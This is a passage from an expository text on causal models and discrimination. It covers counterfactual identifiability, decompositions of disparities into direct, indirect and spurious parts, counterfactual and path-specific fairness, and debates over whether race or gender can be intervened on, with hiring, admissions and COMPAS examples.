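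Something like the second model would arise if committees rewarded a trait such as assertiveness in men but penalised it in women.

These two models are the extremes. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive the limits for a treatment and a recovery, and their formula also applies here. Given only the two rates, the share of applicants who would get in only as men can be anything from 0.14 to 0.55. To get a single number, an analyst has to add an assumption. A common one is monotonicity, which here means that nobody would get in only as a woman, and it selects the first model. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classes it as an assumption because no trial can measure the probability that it sets to zero. Pearl correctly points out that data can contradict monotonicity, as they would if women got in more often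 than men in an experiment. But data that fit monotonicity do not confirm it, since the same rates also fit the second model.

A gap of zero is also compatible with very different counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment with a recovery rate of 50% whether or not patients take it. In one model, it has no effect on anybody. In another, it cures half of the patients and kills the other half, who would have recovered without it. If a patient took the treatment and died, the probability that he would have survived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Similarly, if a university admits men and women at equal rates, gender might affect none of its decisions or determine all of them.

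### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that almost every model has rivals like these. Their theorem relies on the idea of collapse. Layer 3 collapses to layer 2 for a given model if every other model with the same endogenous variables and layer-2 probabilities also has the same layer-3 probabilities. In that case, someone who knew the results of all possible experiments could work out every counterfactual. Collapse to layer 1 is defined analogously.

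By the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the models for which any layer collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero. The theorem covers acyclic models with finitely many endogenous variables, each with finitely many values. Models that agree on every counterfactual probability count as one, and a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1 describes each of them, so each is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Measure generalises volume, and the points where a layer collapses take up no volume in this space, just as a line across a square has no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space therefore has zero probability of being one of these points, which is the sense in which the layers "almost always" remain distinct.

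Observational data (layer 1) never determine every interventional quantity (layer 2), but interventional data can determine every counterfactual quantity (layer 3). Suppose a department admits every man and no woman, so that Y ← X. An experiment that set gender would show that every applicant gets in as a man and none gets in as a woman. In any model that fits this result, every rejected woman would have got in as a man.

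In ordinary cases, we can change the counterfactuals without changing any rate. We can take equal numbers of applicants who would get in either way and applicants who would get in neither way. We then turn half of this combined group into applicants who would get in only as men, and the other half into applicants who would get in only as women. Both admission rates stay the same. Doing this to 41% of applicants from each of these two groups turns the first model above into the second. The general proof uses a similar swap but needs more care because it has to preserve the result of every possible experiment on every variable.

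If layer 3 doesn't collapse, at least one counterfactual can't be determined from the lower layers, but others may be. The theorem concerns what can be inferred from data without further assumptions, and a causal diagram can supply enough assumptions to derive many layer 2 quantities from layer 1. Real institutions are also not random draws from a smooth distribution, and some apply rules without exceptions, like the department that admits only men.

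Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, partly answer this last worry. They asked whether anyone could verify from data that a case is one of the exceptions. Verifying a hypothesis, in their sense, requires a series of tests that would almost certainly accept it in the long run if it were true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. They proved that no assumption strong enough to yield all counterfactuals from observations and experiments can be verified in this sense, even by a researcher who can run every conceivable experiment. The men-only department shows why. Even after it has rejected a million women, its record is consistent with a policy of admitting one woman in ten million, so somebody would have to read the admissions rule to be sure that it excludes all women.

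### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid concludes that analysts should avoid such questions where they can. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argued that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or test analysts' assumptions about it, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also defended a principle he calls Jeffreys's Law, under which two models that no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inferences. The two models of admission violate this principle because they give different answers, 25.5% and 100%.

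Dawid proposes comparing the probable results of the available actions instead. In an example from Dawid and Senn, 49% of a certain kind of patient recover with a treatment and 21% without it. The share who recover only because of the treatment could be anywhere from 28% to 49%, but a doctor doesn't need to know it, because treating all of these patients produces the most recoveries. By the same reasoning, a university choosing between two admissions policies needs only layer 2.

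A rejected applicant who sues is asking about the past, where Dawid's position is less comfortable. He accepts that whether an aspirin cured a headache is a proper question. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he still criticizes how statisticians use counterfactuals but admits, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

One part of Pearl's structural reply is that the equations give counterfactuals a clear meaning. The statement that an applicant would fail as a woman and succeed as a man is not contradictory, because Pearl evaluates each half in its own submodel. The statement picks out a set of units, which in the first model are those with U between 0.45 and 0.59 and have probability 0.14. This answers the charge that such statements are meaningless, but it does not make them testable. In the second model the same statement has probability 0.55, and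 the admission rates do not favour either model.

Pearl also argues that counterfactuals are implicit predictions. To say that aspirin cured someone's headache is to predict that it will help that person next time, and researchers can test this by following people through many headaches. The test assumes that people's relevant characteristics stay the same from one headache to the next, which may be reasonable. The test is much harder to apply to a woman who went through one admissions round, with one interview, and cannot repeat it as a man.

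Pearl's most ambitious argument is that being wrong about a counterfactual does no harm if it has no practical consequences, and that if it has some, they provide a test. A court that compensates a rejected applicant is a counterexample, because its decision has real consequences but nothing that happens afterwards will show whether she would have got in. Pearl is more convincing when he compares counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which mathematicians use to reach results about real ones. An analyst can use untestable quantities in the middle of a calculation as long as the final answer is testable. But this does not justify relying on the share of rejected women who would have got in as men, because that share is itself the final answer and cannot be tested.

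Experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the term "realizability" for the question of which counterfactual distributions physical operations can sample. Suppose the doctors in the drug example write down what they would prescribe, and a researcher then assigns the drug at random. The trial would show that about 5% of the patients whom the doctors would have left untreated survive on the drug. This survival rate is a layer-3 quantity because it combines the treatment that patients would normally get with a different one. No trial can show what share of the patients who died untreated would have survived on the drug, but the model's equations give 2%.

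*Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) argues that potential responses are worth keeping but agrees with Dawid that the usual assumption of independent noise terms is untestable. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, discusses an approach in which the probabilities in a complete causal model are basic, with no hidden noise behind them, so the potential responses have to be independent of each other. For the rates above, this would give a third answer from the same data, that a rejected woman, had she been a man, would have had the same 59% chance as any other man.

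*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes a way to separate interventional claims from counterfactual ones. The analyst first fixes the interventional distributions, which experiments can usually test, and then chooses how an individual's responses under different interventions are related, which experiments cannot test. In the admissions case, the first step gives the admission rates 0.59 and 0.45. The second gives a counterfactual probability of 25.5%, 59%, 100% or something in between, and readers can see that this value depends on the analyst's choice.

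## Measures of discrimination defined by a structural causal model

A structural causal model lets an analyst define the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap as differences between hypothetical rates. An invented hiring example has four variables, each 0 or 1:

- Z is the region where the applicant's family lives, 1 for a prosperous region and 0 for a poor one.
- X is the applicant's ethnic group, 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority.
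- W is 1 if the applicant has a vocational certificate.
- Y is 1 if the applicant gets a job offer.

The noise terms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the equations are:

- Z ← 1 if U_Z < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X ← 1 if U_X < 0.3 + 0.4Z, otherwise 0
- W ← 1 if U_W < 0.4 + 0.2X, otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.1X + 0.3W + 0.2Z, otherwise 0

Each ethnic group has half of the applicants. The prosperous region is home to 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority have the certificate. The offer rates are therefore:

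- P(y | x1) = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.52
- P(y | x0) = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.28

The gap is 0.24.

### The standard fairness model

The example fits a template that Plecko and Bareinboim call the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts every recorded variable apart from X and Y into confounders Z, which X does not affect, and mediators W, which X may affect. The diagram has arrows from X and Z to W, and from X, Z and W to Y. X and Z may be related through an arrow Z → X or through a hidden common cause. For COMPAS, Z contains age and sex, and W contains juvenile offences, earlier offences and the degree of the charge. For Berkeley, Z is empty and W is the department.

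Analysts seldom know how all the variables within a group affect each other, but the main measures don't require this knowledge. Plecko and Bareinboim proved that arrows inside Z or inside W do not change the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the gap. For example, an analyst of COMPAS doesn't need to know whether juvenile offences lead to later ones.

The template rules out hidden common causes between its four groups of variables, except between X and Z. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) point out in *Fairness in Decision-Making* that it can fit any distribution of those variables. The template is therefore widely applicable, but no data on those variables can show that it is wrong.

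Researchers can disagree about whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Plecko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) draws an arrow from race to neighbourhood in a policing example, because segregated housing limited where people could live. On that view, neighbourhood is a mediator, and the disparity due to it counts as indirect instead of spurious.

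### The total effect and nested counterfactuals

The total effect of X on Y is the difference between the rate of y when X is set to x1 and the rate when X is set to x0, P(y_x1) − P(y_x0). In the hiring example it is 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16. Half of the applicants are still in each region under both interventions, so region contributes nothing to the difference.

The total effect combines the direct route with the route through the certificate. To separate them, the analyst needs the offer rate for applicants whom employers treat as members of the majority but who have only the certificates they would have had as members of the minority. This is a nested counterfactual, Y_{x1, W_x0}, the outcome when X is set to x1 and W takes the value it would have had under x0. For one unit, the analyst first solves the model with X = x0 to find W, then solves for Y with X = x1 and W held at that value.

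Take a minority applicant from the poor region with U_W = 0.5 and U_Y = 0.3:

| Version of the applicant | Certificate | Threshold for an offer | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | no | 0.1 | no |
| Majority, with the minority version's certificate status | no | 0.2 | no |
| Majority | yes | 0.5 | yes |

Belonging to the majority would have got this applicant an offer, but only because it would have led to a certificate.

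In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) find the same construction in a 1996 opinion of a US appeals court. The court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Changing the employee's race corresponds to setting X to the other value, and holding "everything else" the same corresponds to keeping the mediators as they were.

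Sometimes a cause has separable parts that can take different values. In an example from Nabi and Shpitser, smoking exposes a person to nicotine and to smoke, and only the smoke causes lung cancer. A nicotine patch gives someone a smoker's nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. Researchers do something similar when they send employers résumés, changing only the name and keeping the qualifications the same.

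### Adding and subtracting terms

Zhang and Bareinboim define the three parts for a particular group, such as the people who actually have X = x0. Starting from the minority's actual rate, the analyst changes one thing at a time:

| Applicants | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants as they are | P(y \| x0) | 0.28 |
| The same people, if employers treated them as majority | P(y_{x1, W_x0} \| x0) | 0.38 |
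| The same people, if they also had the certificates they would have had as majority | P(y_x1 \| x0) | 0.44 |
| Majority applicants as they are | P(y \| x1) | 0.52 |

The last two rows both concern people with X = 1, but in one of them X is 1 only by supposition. Those people still live where minority applicants live, so the remaining difference comes from region. Adding and subtracting the two middle rates splits the gap into three:

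P(y | x1) − P(y | x0) =

- [P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0) − P(y | x0)], the direct part, 0.10
- plus [P(y_x1 | x0) − P(y_{x1, W_x0} | x0)], the indirect part, 0.06
- plus [P(y | x1) − P(y_x1 | x0)], the spurious part, 0.08

The equation holds for any structural equations and any noise distribution because the middle terms cancel. Zhang and Bareinboim call it the causal explanation formula.

Their version has minus signs that can confuse readers. They write each effect as a move from one value of X to another. Their direct effect, DE_{x0,x1}(y | x0), goes from x0 to x1 and equals 0.10. Their indirect and spurious effects in the same formula go from x1 back to x0, so here they are −0.06 and −0.08:

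gap = DE_{x0,x1}(y | x0) − IE_{x1,x0}(y | x0) − SE_{x1,x0}(y) = 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.08

Group labels can also cause mistakes, because swapping them reverses the sign of the gap. Zhang and Bareinboim use x1 for the disadvantaged group, whereas x1 in the Berkeley and hiring examples is the group with the higher rate.

The order of the changes can also affect the size of each contribution. In the hiring example the contributions add up, so an analyst who starts with region, then changes the certificate and then the employers' treatment gets the same three numbers. The order does matter under the Berkeley rule in which science departments admit 80% of men and 10% of women, while arts departments admit 10% of everyone. With 70% of men and 50% of women choosing science, the gap is 0.59 − 0.10 = 0.49. If the analyst changes the committees' treatment of women first, the direct part is 0.35 and the indirect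 part is 0.14. If the analyst changes department choice first, the indirect part is zero, because moving to science does not raise a woman's chance of admission, and the direct part is 0.49. The 14 points that are indirect in one order and direct in the other require both a difference in choice and unequal treatment, which a report that gives only one order would hide.

The spurious part has a misleading name, because it may matter a great deal to the people affected. Zhang and Bareinboim count redlining, in which banks refuse loans in certain districts, as a possible case of spurious discrimination. But attributing a disparity to the spurious part can also clear an employer of discrimination. In another of their examples, a company hires only people with more education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers get fewer jobs, but religion has no total, direct or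 indirect effect on hiring.

The formula can also help design a remedy. If employers in the hiring example stopped considering ethnicity, and nothing else changed, a gap of 0.14 would remain. A preference for minority applicants would shrink this gap. A preference of 14 percentage points would close it, and a larger one would put the majority behind. Zhang and Bareinboim propose that a preference counts as "narrowly tailored", the standard that US courts have applied to affirmative action, if it is between zero and the size of the remaining gap. This definition limits the size of a preference but doesn't address whether an employer may use one at all.

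### When a measure is zero although discrimination exists

Plecko and Bareinboim call a measure admissible for a route if it is always zero when the model lacks that route. If the model is right, a nonzero value of an admissible measure proves that the route exists. The gap is not admissible for any single route, because the other two can produce it. The gap can also be zero when routes exist but their effects cancel out, as in the Berkeley model.

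The direct effect is admissible for the direct route, but a direct effect of zero doesn't prove that the decision-maker ignores X. Plecko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half of the applicants are young, so the direct effect in the whole population is zero, even though the company uses gender in every decision.

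An effect can be larger in a narrow group than it is on average across a wider population. Women in this example are more often young, so the direct effect is between 3 and 4 points among female applicants, but it is the full 20 points among younger applicants. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore call the measures for narrower groups more powerful. In the standard fairness model, an analyst can determine effects for groups as narrow as people with the same confounders. For people who also share the same mediators or the same outcome, the data and the diagram are generally not enough to determine the effects.

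### Counterfactual fairness

The measures so far describe an existing gap. Kusner and colleagues wanted a standard for building new predictors, such as a program that scores applicants. They call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if changing a person's protected attribute, along with everything that depends on it, would leave the distribution of predictions for that person the same:

P(Ŷ_x = y | x, z, w) = P(Ŷ_x′ = y | x, z, w)

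for every prediction y, every other value x′ of the protected attribute and every combination of recorded features. The calculation uses the three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

Individual-level measures compare predictions for the same person because the average effect can be zero even when some people are harmed and others benefit, as with a treatment that cures half of the patients and kills the rest.

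A predictor satisfies the criterion if it uses only non-descendants of X, which are the variables that no chain of arrows from X reaches. Changing X does not change these variables, so the prediction stays the same. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Leaving X out of the inputs, however, does not guarantee that a predictor satisfies the criterion. Suppose members of one ethnic group like red cars more than others do, and so do aggressive drivers of any group, but only aggressive driving causes accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge the group even though it does not use ethnicity.

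To see how the insurer could avoid this, let liking for red be W = 2X + U, where X is 1 for group members and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A group member with W = 5 has an aggressiveness of 5 − 2 = 3. If the same driver were not in the group, W would be 3 and aggressiveness would still be 3. A premium based on W − 2X is therefore counterfactually fair, and the insurer needs to know the driver's ethnicity to calculate it.

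Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumptions for building such predictors:

1. Use only recorded variables that X does not affect. The analyst needs to know which variables come after X, but no equations. Often few or no variables qualify.
2. Assume unrecorded causes of the recorded variables, such as a student's knowledge, and estimate their probable values for each person.
3. Assume exact equations, for example that a test score is a function of its parents plus an error term, then calculate each person's error term and use it as an input.

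Higher levels extract more information from the data but rest on stronger assumptions.

One of Plecko and Bareinboim's criticisms of the criterion is that effects along different causal paths can cancel out in the total effect. In their example, women perform one unit better than men, and the company pays men one unit more for the same performance. Each woman would earn the same if she were a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair even though the company discriminates directly. Someone who cares only about each person's final pay might accept this result, but it would be hard to defend under the doctrine of disparate treatment.

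They also object that the criterion ignores the spurious part. In the hiring example, region is the only non-descendant of ethnicity. A rule that makes offers to everyone in the prosperous region and nobody else is counterfactually fair, yet it hires 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority. Kusner and colleagues anticipated such cases and answered that the causes of a protected attribute should normally be protected too, so an analyst who protects race should also protect the mother's race. But if region is protected, the employer has no recorded variable left to use. The answer also doesn't help when the common cause is unrecorded, as with the association between race and age in the COMPAS data.

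The same rule is relevant to a dispute about whether the criterion amounts to demographic parity, which requires the gap to be zero. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* take opposite sides. According to the supplement to Kusner and colleagues, parity follows if the analyst can calculate from the records all the noise that the predictor uses, and if the inputs are unrelated to the protected attribute. The car insurer meets this condition if aggressiveness is equally common in all groups. The rule based on region doesn't, because region is related to ethnicity.

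### The law school experiment

In 2017 Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's average first-year grade from their earlier grade-point average and score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. The researchers believed that race and sex influence all three, so no recorded input qualified for the first level.

For the second level they assumed that an unrecorded variable, knowledge, affects both earlier results and the first-year grade, and that it is independent of race and sex. They estimated it for each student and used only the estimate for prediction. For the third level they predicted the earlier grades and the LSAT score from race and sex, and used what was left over. They fitted every predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest. The root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large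 errors, was:

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | earlier grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | earlier grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, second level | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, third level | leftover parts of earlier grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were 5% to 6% larger than the full predictor's. If the researchers are right that the first-year grades are biased, this difference overstates the loss in accuracy, because a predictor that reproduces the bias scores better when tested against those grades.

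To check the two ordinary predictors for fairness, the researchers generated students from the second-level model, changed their race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the full predictor's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware predictor's. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted model had only weak links from sex to the earlier results. The check assumes that the second-level model is correct, so it shows what the criterion implies under that model rather than how law schools work. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) reanalysed 5,000 of the records with a different kind of counterfactual and concluded that the choice between kinds can affect which models to use.

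### Allowed and forbidden paths

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the protected attribute X as unfair. In the Berkeley case, it would forbid any difference that arises from department choice. Path-specific fairness instead requires that X have no effect on the decision Y along a chosen set of paths. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a general method in which the analyst goes through the variables in causal order, passing on the changed value of X along the chosen paths and the original value along all others. This is equivalent to counterfactual fairness if the set contains every path from X to Y, and to a ban on direct discrimination if it contains only the arrow X → Y.

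Nabi and Shpitser proposed fitting a predictive model that stays as close to the data as possible while keeping the effect along the forbidden paths within a set limit. They tried this on COMPAS data, with reoffending as the outcome and the direct path from race as the only forbidden path. In the unconstrained model, being African-American rather than White raised the odds of reoffending by a factor of 1.3. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered the accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving out race instead lowered it to 64.0%.

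Nabi and Shpitser's method discards information about individuals. Because new cases come from the unfair world, it averages over the mediators instead of using each person's own values, so two defendants with very different records may get the same prediction. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) corrects the mediators instead. Suppose men score 5 points higher on a test because schools coach them better, and the analyst considers that path unfair. A man's score of 80 is then corrected to 75, while a woman's 80 stays the same. The correction preserves differences between individuals, but it depends on having the right equation for the test score.

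Neither method determines which paths to forbid. Nabi and Shpitser call this choice a "domain specific issue". A fitness test that fewer women pass may be acceptable for construction work but not for accounting. They would also forbid a construction firm to consider how many children an applicant has, since women's careers should not suffer because they bear children. Sometimes one variable carries both permitted and forbidden influence. In an example from *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the protected attribute is allowed to affect a variable through a second, permitted variable, but not directly.

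Experts can disagree about whether a causal path is fair. Kusner and colleagues accept the path through department choice at Berkeley if the choice was under the applicant's control, and Chiappa and Gillam also regard it as fair. Someone who blames schooling for those choices could reasonably disagree. For their COMPAS analysis, Nabi and Shpitser assumed "for illustration" that the path through earlier convictions is fair. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, that assumption wrongly counts part of the disparity as fair. Legislators and courts have the authority to settle such questions, but when they have not done so, whoever builds the model must decide.

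### What each measure requires

The measures differ in how far they go beyond ordinary data:

| Measure | Layer of the hierarchy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1, associational | compares observed rates |
| Total effect | 2, interventional | compares two interventions on X |
| Spurious effect | 3, counterfactual | asks how people with one value of X would fare under the other |
| Direct, indirect and path-specific effects | 3, counterfactual | give X different values for different variables |
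| Counterfactual fairness | 3, counterfactual | compares a person's prediction with the one under another value of X |

With only two groups, an analyst can calculate the spurious effect from an experiment and ordinary data, although its layer suggests that more is needed. In the hiring example, an experiment that set everyone's ethnicity to the majority would give a rate of 0.48. This is the average of 0.52 for actual majority applicants and the unknown rate for minority applicants in the experiment, so the unknown rate must be 0.44. Such an experiment is not enough to calculate direct and indirect effects, but an analyst can calculate them from ordinary data if the standard fairness model holds.

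Checking existing decisions for counterfactual fairness is much harder. Plecko and Bareinboim modify their salary example so that a woman who performs above the average for women would, as a man, have performed below the average for men. The data and the diagram stay the same, but the salaries are no longer counterfactually fair. A new predictor built at Kusner and colleagues' first level avoids this problem because it is fair whatever the equations are, as long as X has no effect on its inputs.

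Plecko and Bareinboim's faircause, a package for the statistical language R, estimates the parts of the gap under the standard fairness model. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends counterfactual fairness to programs that learn from rewards how to make a series of decisions. An analyst using either one still has to decide which variables the protected attribute affects, and the software will not detect a mistake in that decision.

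## Whether race or gender can be set in a structural equation

Apart from the gap itself, every measure of discrimination in the previous section replaces the equation for X with a constant. This has an obvious meaning when X is a drug, which a doctor can prescribe or withhold, but a much less obvious one when X is an applicant's race or gender. One objection is that nobody could set a person's race or gender, even in principle. Another is that race and gender are not separate enough from names, schooling or choice of career to have equations of their own.

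### No causation without manipulation

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that only something that could be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause. He and Donald Rubin had a slogan for this, "no causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The effect of a treatment on a unit is the difference between that unit's outcome with the treatment and the same unit's outcome without it.
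2. It must therefore be possible, at least hypothetically, to expose the same unit to either condition.
3. Race is an attribute of a person, and changing it would produce a different person.
4. A claim that race caused an outcome therefore only describes an association across different people.

In a structural causal model, the third premise challenges the submodel M_x. Its equations can be written down, but Holland denies that they describe the same unit. Pearl's definition formally avoids this conclusion. It defines a unit as a setting u of the exogenous variables, and race is endogenous, so the unit stays the same when race changes. But this doesn't settle whether the person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, takes her title from a television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy makes himself up as a white man and walks around New York. She doubts that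 "a white Eddie Murphy" means anything, because living as a Black man in the United States shaped his education, speech and humour. In a structural model, these are all mediators that change along with X. Only the exogenous variables keep their values, and they may not be enough to make the resulting person Eddie Murphy.

Pearl replies that do(x) is an operation on equations and does not require that x can be manipulated in practice. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) attributes the same position to the economist James Heckman and the philosopher Clark Glymour, who hold that practical or ethical obstacles to manipulating something do not affect whether it is a cause. Heckman accuses Holland of confusing the definition of an effect with the difficulty of estimating it. Clark and Madelyn Glymour state their conclusion in the title of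 a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*.

In *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), Pearl added that the effect of something nobody can set still carries information about things people can set. In the hiring example, the total effect of ethnicity is 16 points. That is how much of the 24-point gap would disappear, without changing anyone's ethnicity, if minority applicants got certificates at the majority's rate and employers treated them as they treat the majority.

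This defence leaves open which change do(x) stands for. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that the problem with race is often that there are too many possible interventions. One could change a person's appearance, how others see that person, or whether the society has racial disparities at all, and each change would have different effects. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagined altering the genes of a fetus. But that intervention doesn't fit the question of a candidate who was rejected for a job last week, because if she had spent her whole life as a member of another race, she might never have applied. Pearl and the Glymours defend do(x) in general, without tying it to a particular experiment, so the analyst has to specify one.

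### Moving the intervention to the employer's mind

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the decision-maker instead of the applicant, with the race that the decision-maker perceives as the treatment. This treatment is easy to manipulate, because an employer could believe the same file came from a Black or a white applicant. It also happens at a definite time, when the employer first perceives the applicant's race. Schooling and work experience come earlier, so an analyst can hold them fixed without removing part of the effect.

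The choice of that moment can decide a case. In *United States v. Johnson* (2015), a government expert analysed 20,059 traffic stops by a sheriff's office in North Carolina to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers more harshly. The judge objected that the analysis left out factors such as the drivers' behaviour towards the deputies. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, the expert was right to leave these out, because the deputies had already perceived the drivers' ethnicity and what they noted afterwards could itself reflect discrimination.

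Greiner and Rubin concede that their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Weinberger adds that perceived race cannot replace race throughout a model. An employer's perception of an applicant's race may explain why she gets no offer, but it cannot explain why she has fewer qualifications, which depend on events years before she applied. An analyst who includes only perceived race can therefore study the direct path but not the indirect or spurious ones.

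### When the effects are part of the cause

Kohler-Hausmann thinks that the debate about manipulability misses the real problem. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, she and the philosopher Lily Hu direct a different objection at Pearl's models. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, who reject its conclusion, state it in four steps:

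1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if an intervention on it is separable from interventions on the other variables.
3. Race is a social construction. Names, schooling and employment history are partly what race consists of, so no such separation is possible.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

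The second step is the autonomy requirement in Pearl's definition, usually called modularity in this debate. The third step is the claim that race does not meet this requirement. This step also gives a reason to question the list V of endogenous variables. If neighbourhood is part of race, an arrow from race to neighbourhood makes no sense, just as water does not cause the hydrogen that is part of it.

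Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the idea with a diagram of religion, which might have arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. If we replaced the equation for Mass so that all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, autonomy would require every other equation to stay the same, including the one for how employers respond to Catholics. But "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means today. A lapsed Catholic who never goes to Mass is not a counterexample, because the claim is about the category rather than each member.

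They make the same argument about Berkeley. If women chose mathematics as often as men do, mathematics would stop being a male subject, and being a woman who applies to it would mean something different. The equation for admission might then change along with the equation for department choice. This matters for the direct effect, which requires treating an applicant as a man in the equation for admission and as a woman in the equation for department choice.

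Another example concerns why the direct effect of gender on admission matters morally. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. It would become one if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as inferior. Similarly, the direct effect of gender on admission is troubling because of gender's other effects, so an analyst who isolates the direct effect leaves out the reason it matters.

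The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made a related criticism, using the example of a carburettor for which no equation can be changed without affecting the others. Pearl replied that a theorist can imagine stopping one component even if no tool could do it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that this may work for a machine part, but that a social category becomes a different category when someone imagines stopping one of its components.

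Their objection combines two claims that deserve different answers. The first predicts that committees would behave differently in a society where men and women chose the same subjects. It resembles Lucas's objection to economic models, and it is a good reason to distrust forecasts of large social changes. It is weaker for a single case, because one more woman in the mathematics department does not change what mathematics means to the committee. The second claim is conceptual: department choice is part of gender rather than a result of it. No admissions data could settle this. In the model where committees ignore gender, the 14-point gap is entirely indirect. If the conceptual claim is right, the gap still needs explaining, but it cannot be divided into direct and indirect parts. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace this division with a diagram of what makes up the category and a moral theory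 of how to treat people given what the category is. They only sketch such diagrams, and an analyst could not yet calculate anything from them.

Some modellers accept part of the criticism. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) describe a bank that refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. The usual test compares her with men who have similar salaries and balances. Alvarez and Ruggieri first use abduction, action and prediction to estimate that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, and then compare her with men whose figures are close to those. Their method found more potential cases of discrimination than the usual test. It addresses the complaint that analysts change gender and leave everything else unchanged. It does not address the objection about autonomy, because salary still has its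 own equation in which gender is a cause. The test is also demanding, because a bank can fail it even when it applies the same salary threshold to everybody.

### Components and signals

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", whose elements include skin colour, dialect, name and neighbourhood. A researcher can manipulate one element without manipulating race as a whole. But race then has no single effect, because changing a dialect and changing a neighbourhood are different interventions. Kohler-Hausmann also doubts that an element keeps its effect when others change. Mossé and colleagues give the example of a researcher who floods a city with job applications from men named Jamal, which might change how employers there perceive the name.

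Weinberger keeps race as a variable and analyses names as signals of it. An ordinary intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, so a name that a researcher assigns at random no longer depends on race. The employer doesn't know this and still treats the name as evidence of race. If the name conveys race and nothing else of interest, a difference in the employer's response is evidence of racial discrimination and not merely of a dislike of certain names. Weinberger argues that race can be a social construction without being identical to its signals, so researchers could vary the signals without varying race.

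Weinberger limits the analysis to cases where a person or institution detects someone's race, which excludes redlining and broader social patterns. Mossé and colleagues also object that, to protect autonomy, he would have to classify universities, social class and relations of subordination as signals too. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

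### Two experiments on hiring

Correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers invented applications, are a test case for all these positions. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They assigned the names at random, so applicants with typically white and typically Black names had equally good résumés on average. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters used a similar design on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022).

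| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline, Rose and Walters |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | nearly 5,000 | more than 83,000 |
| Employers | advertisers in two cities | 108 of the largest US companies |
| Response rate, white names | 9.65% | about 25% |
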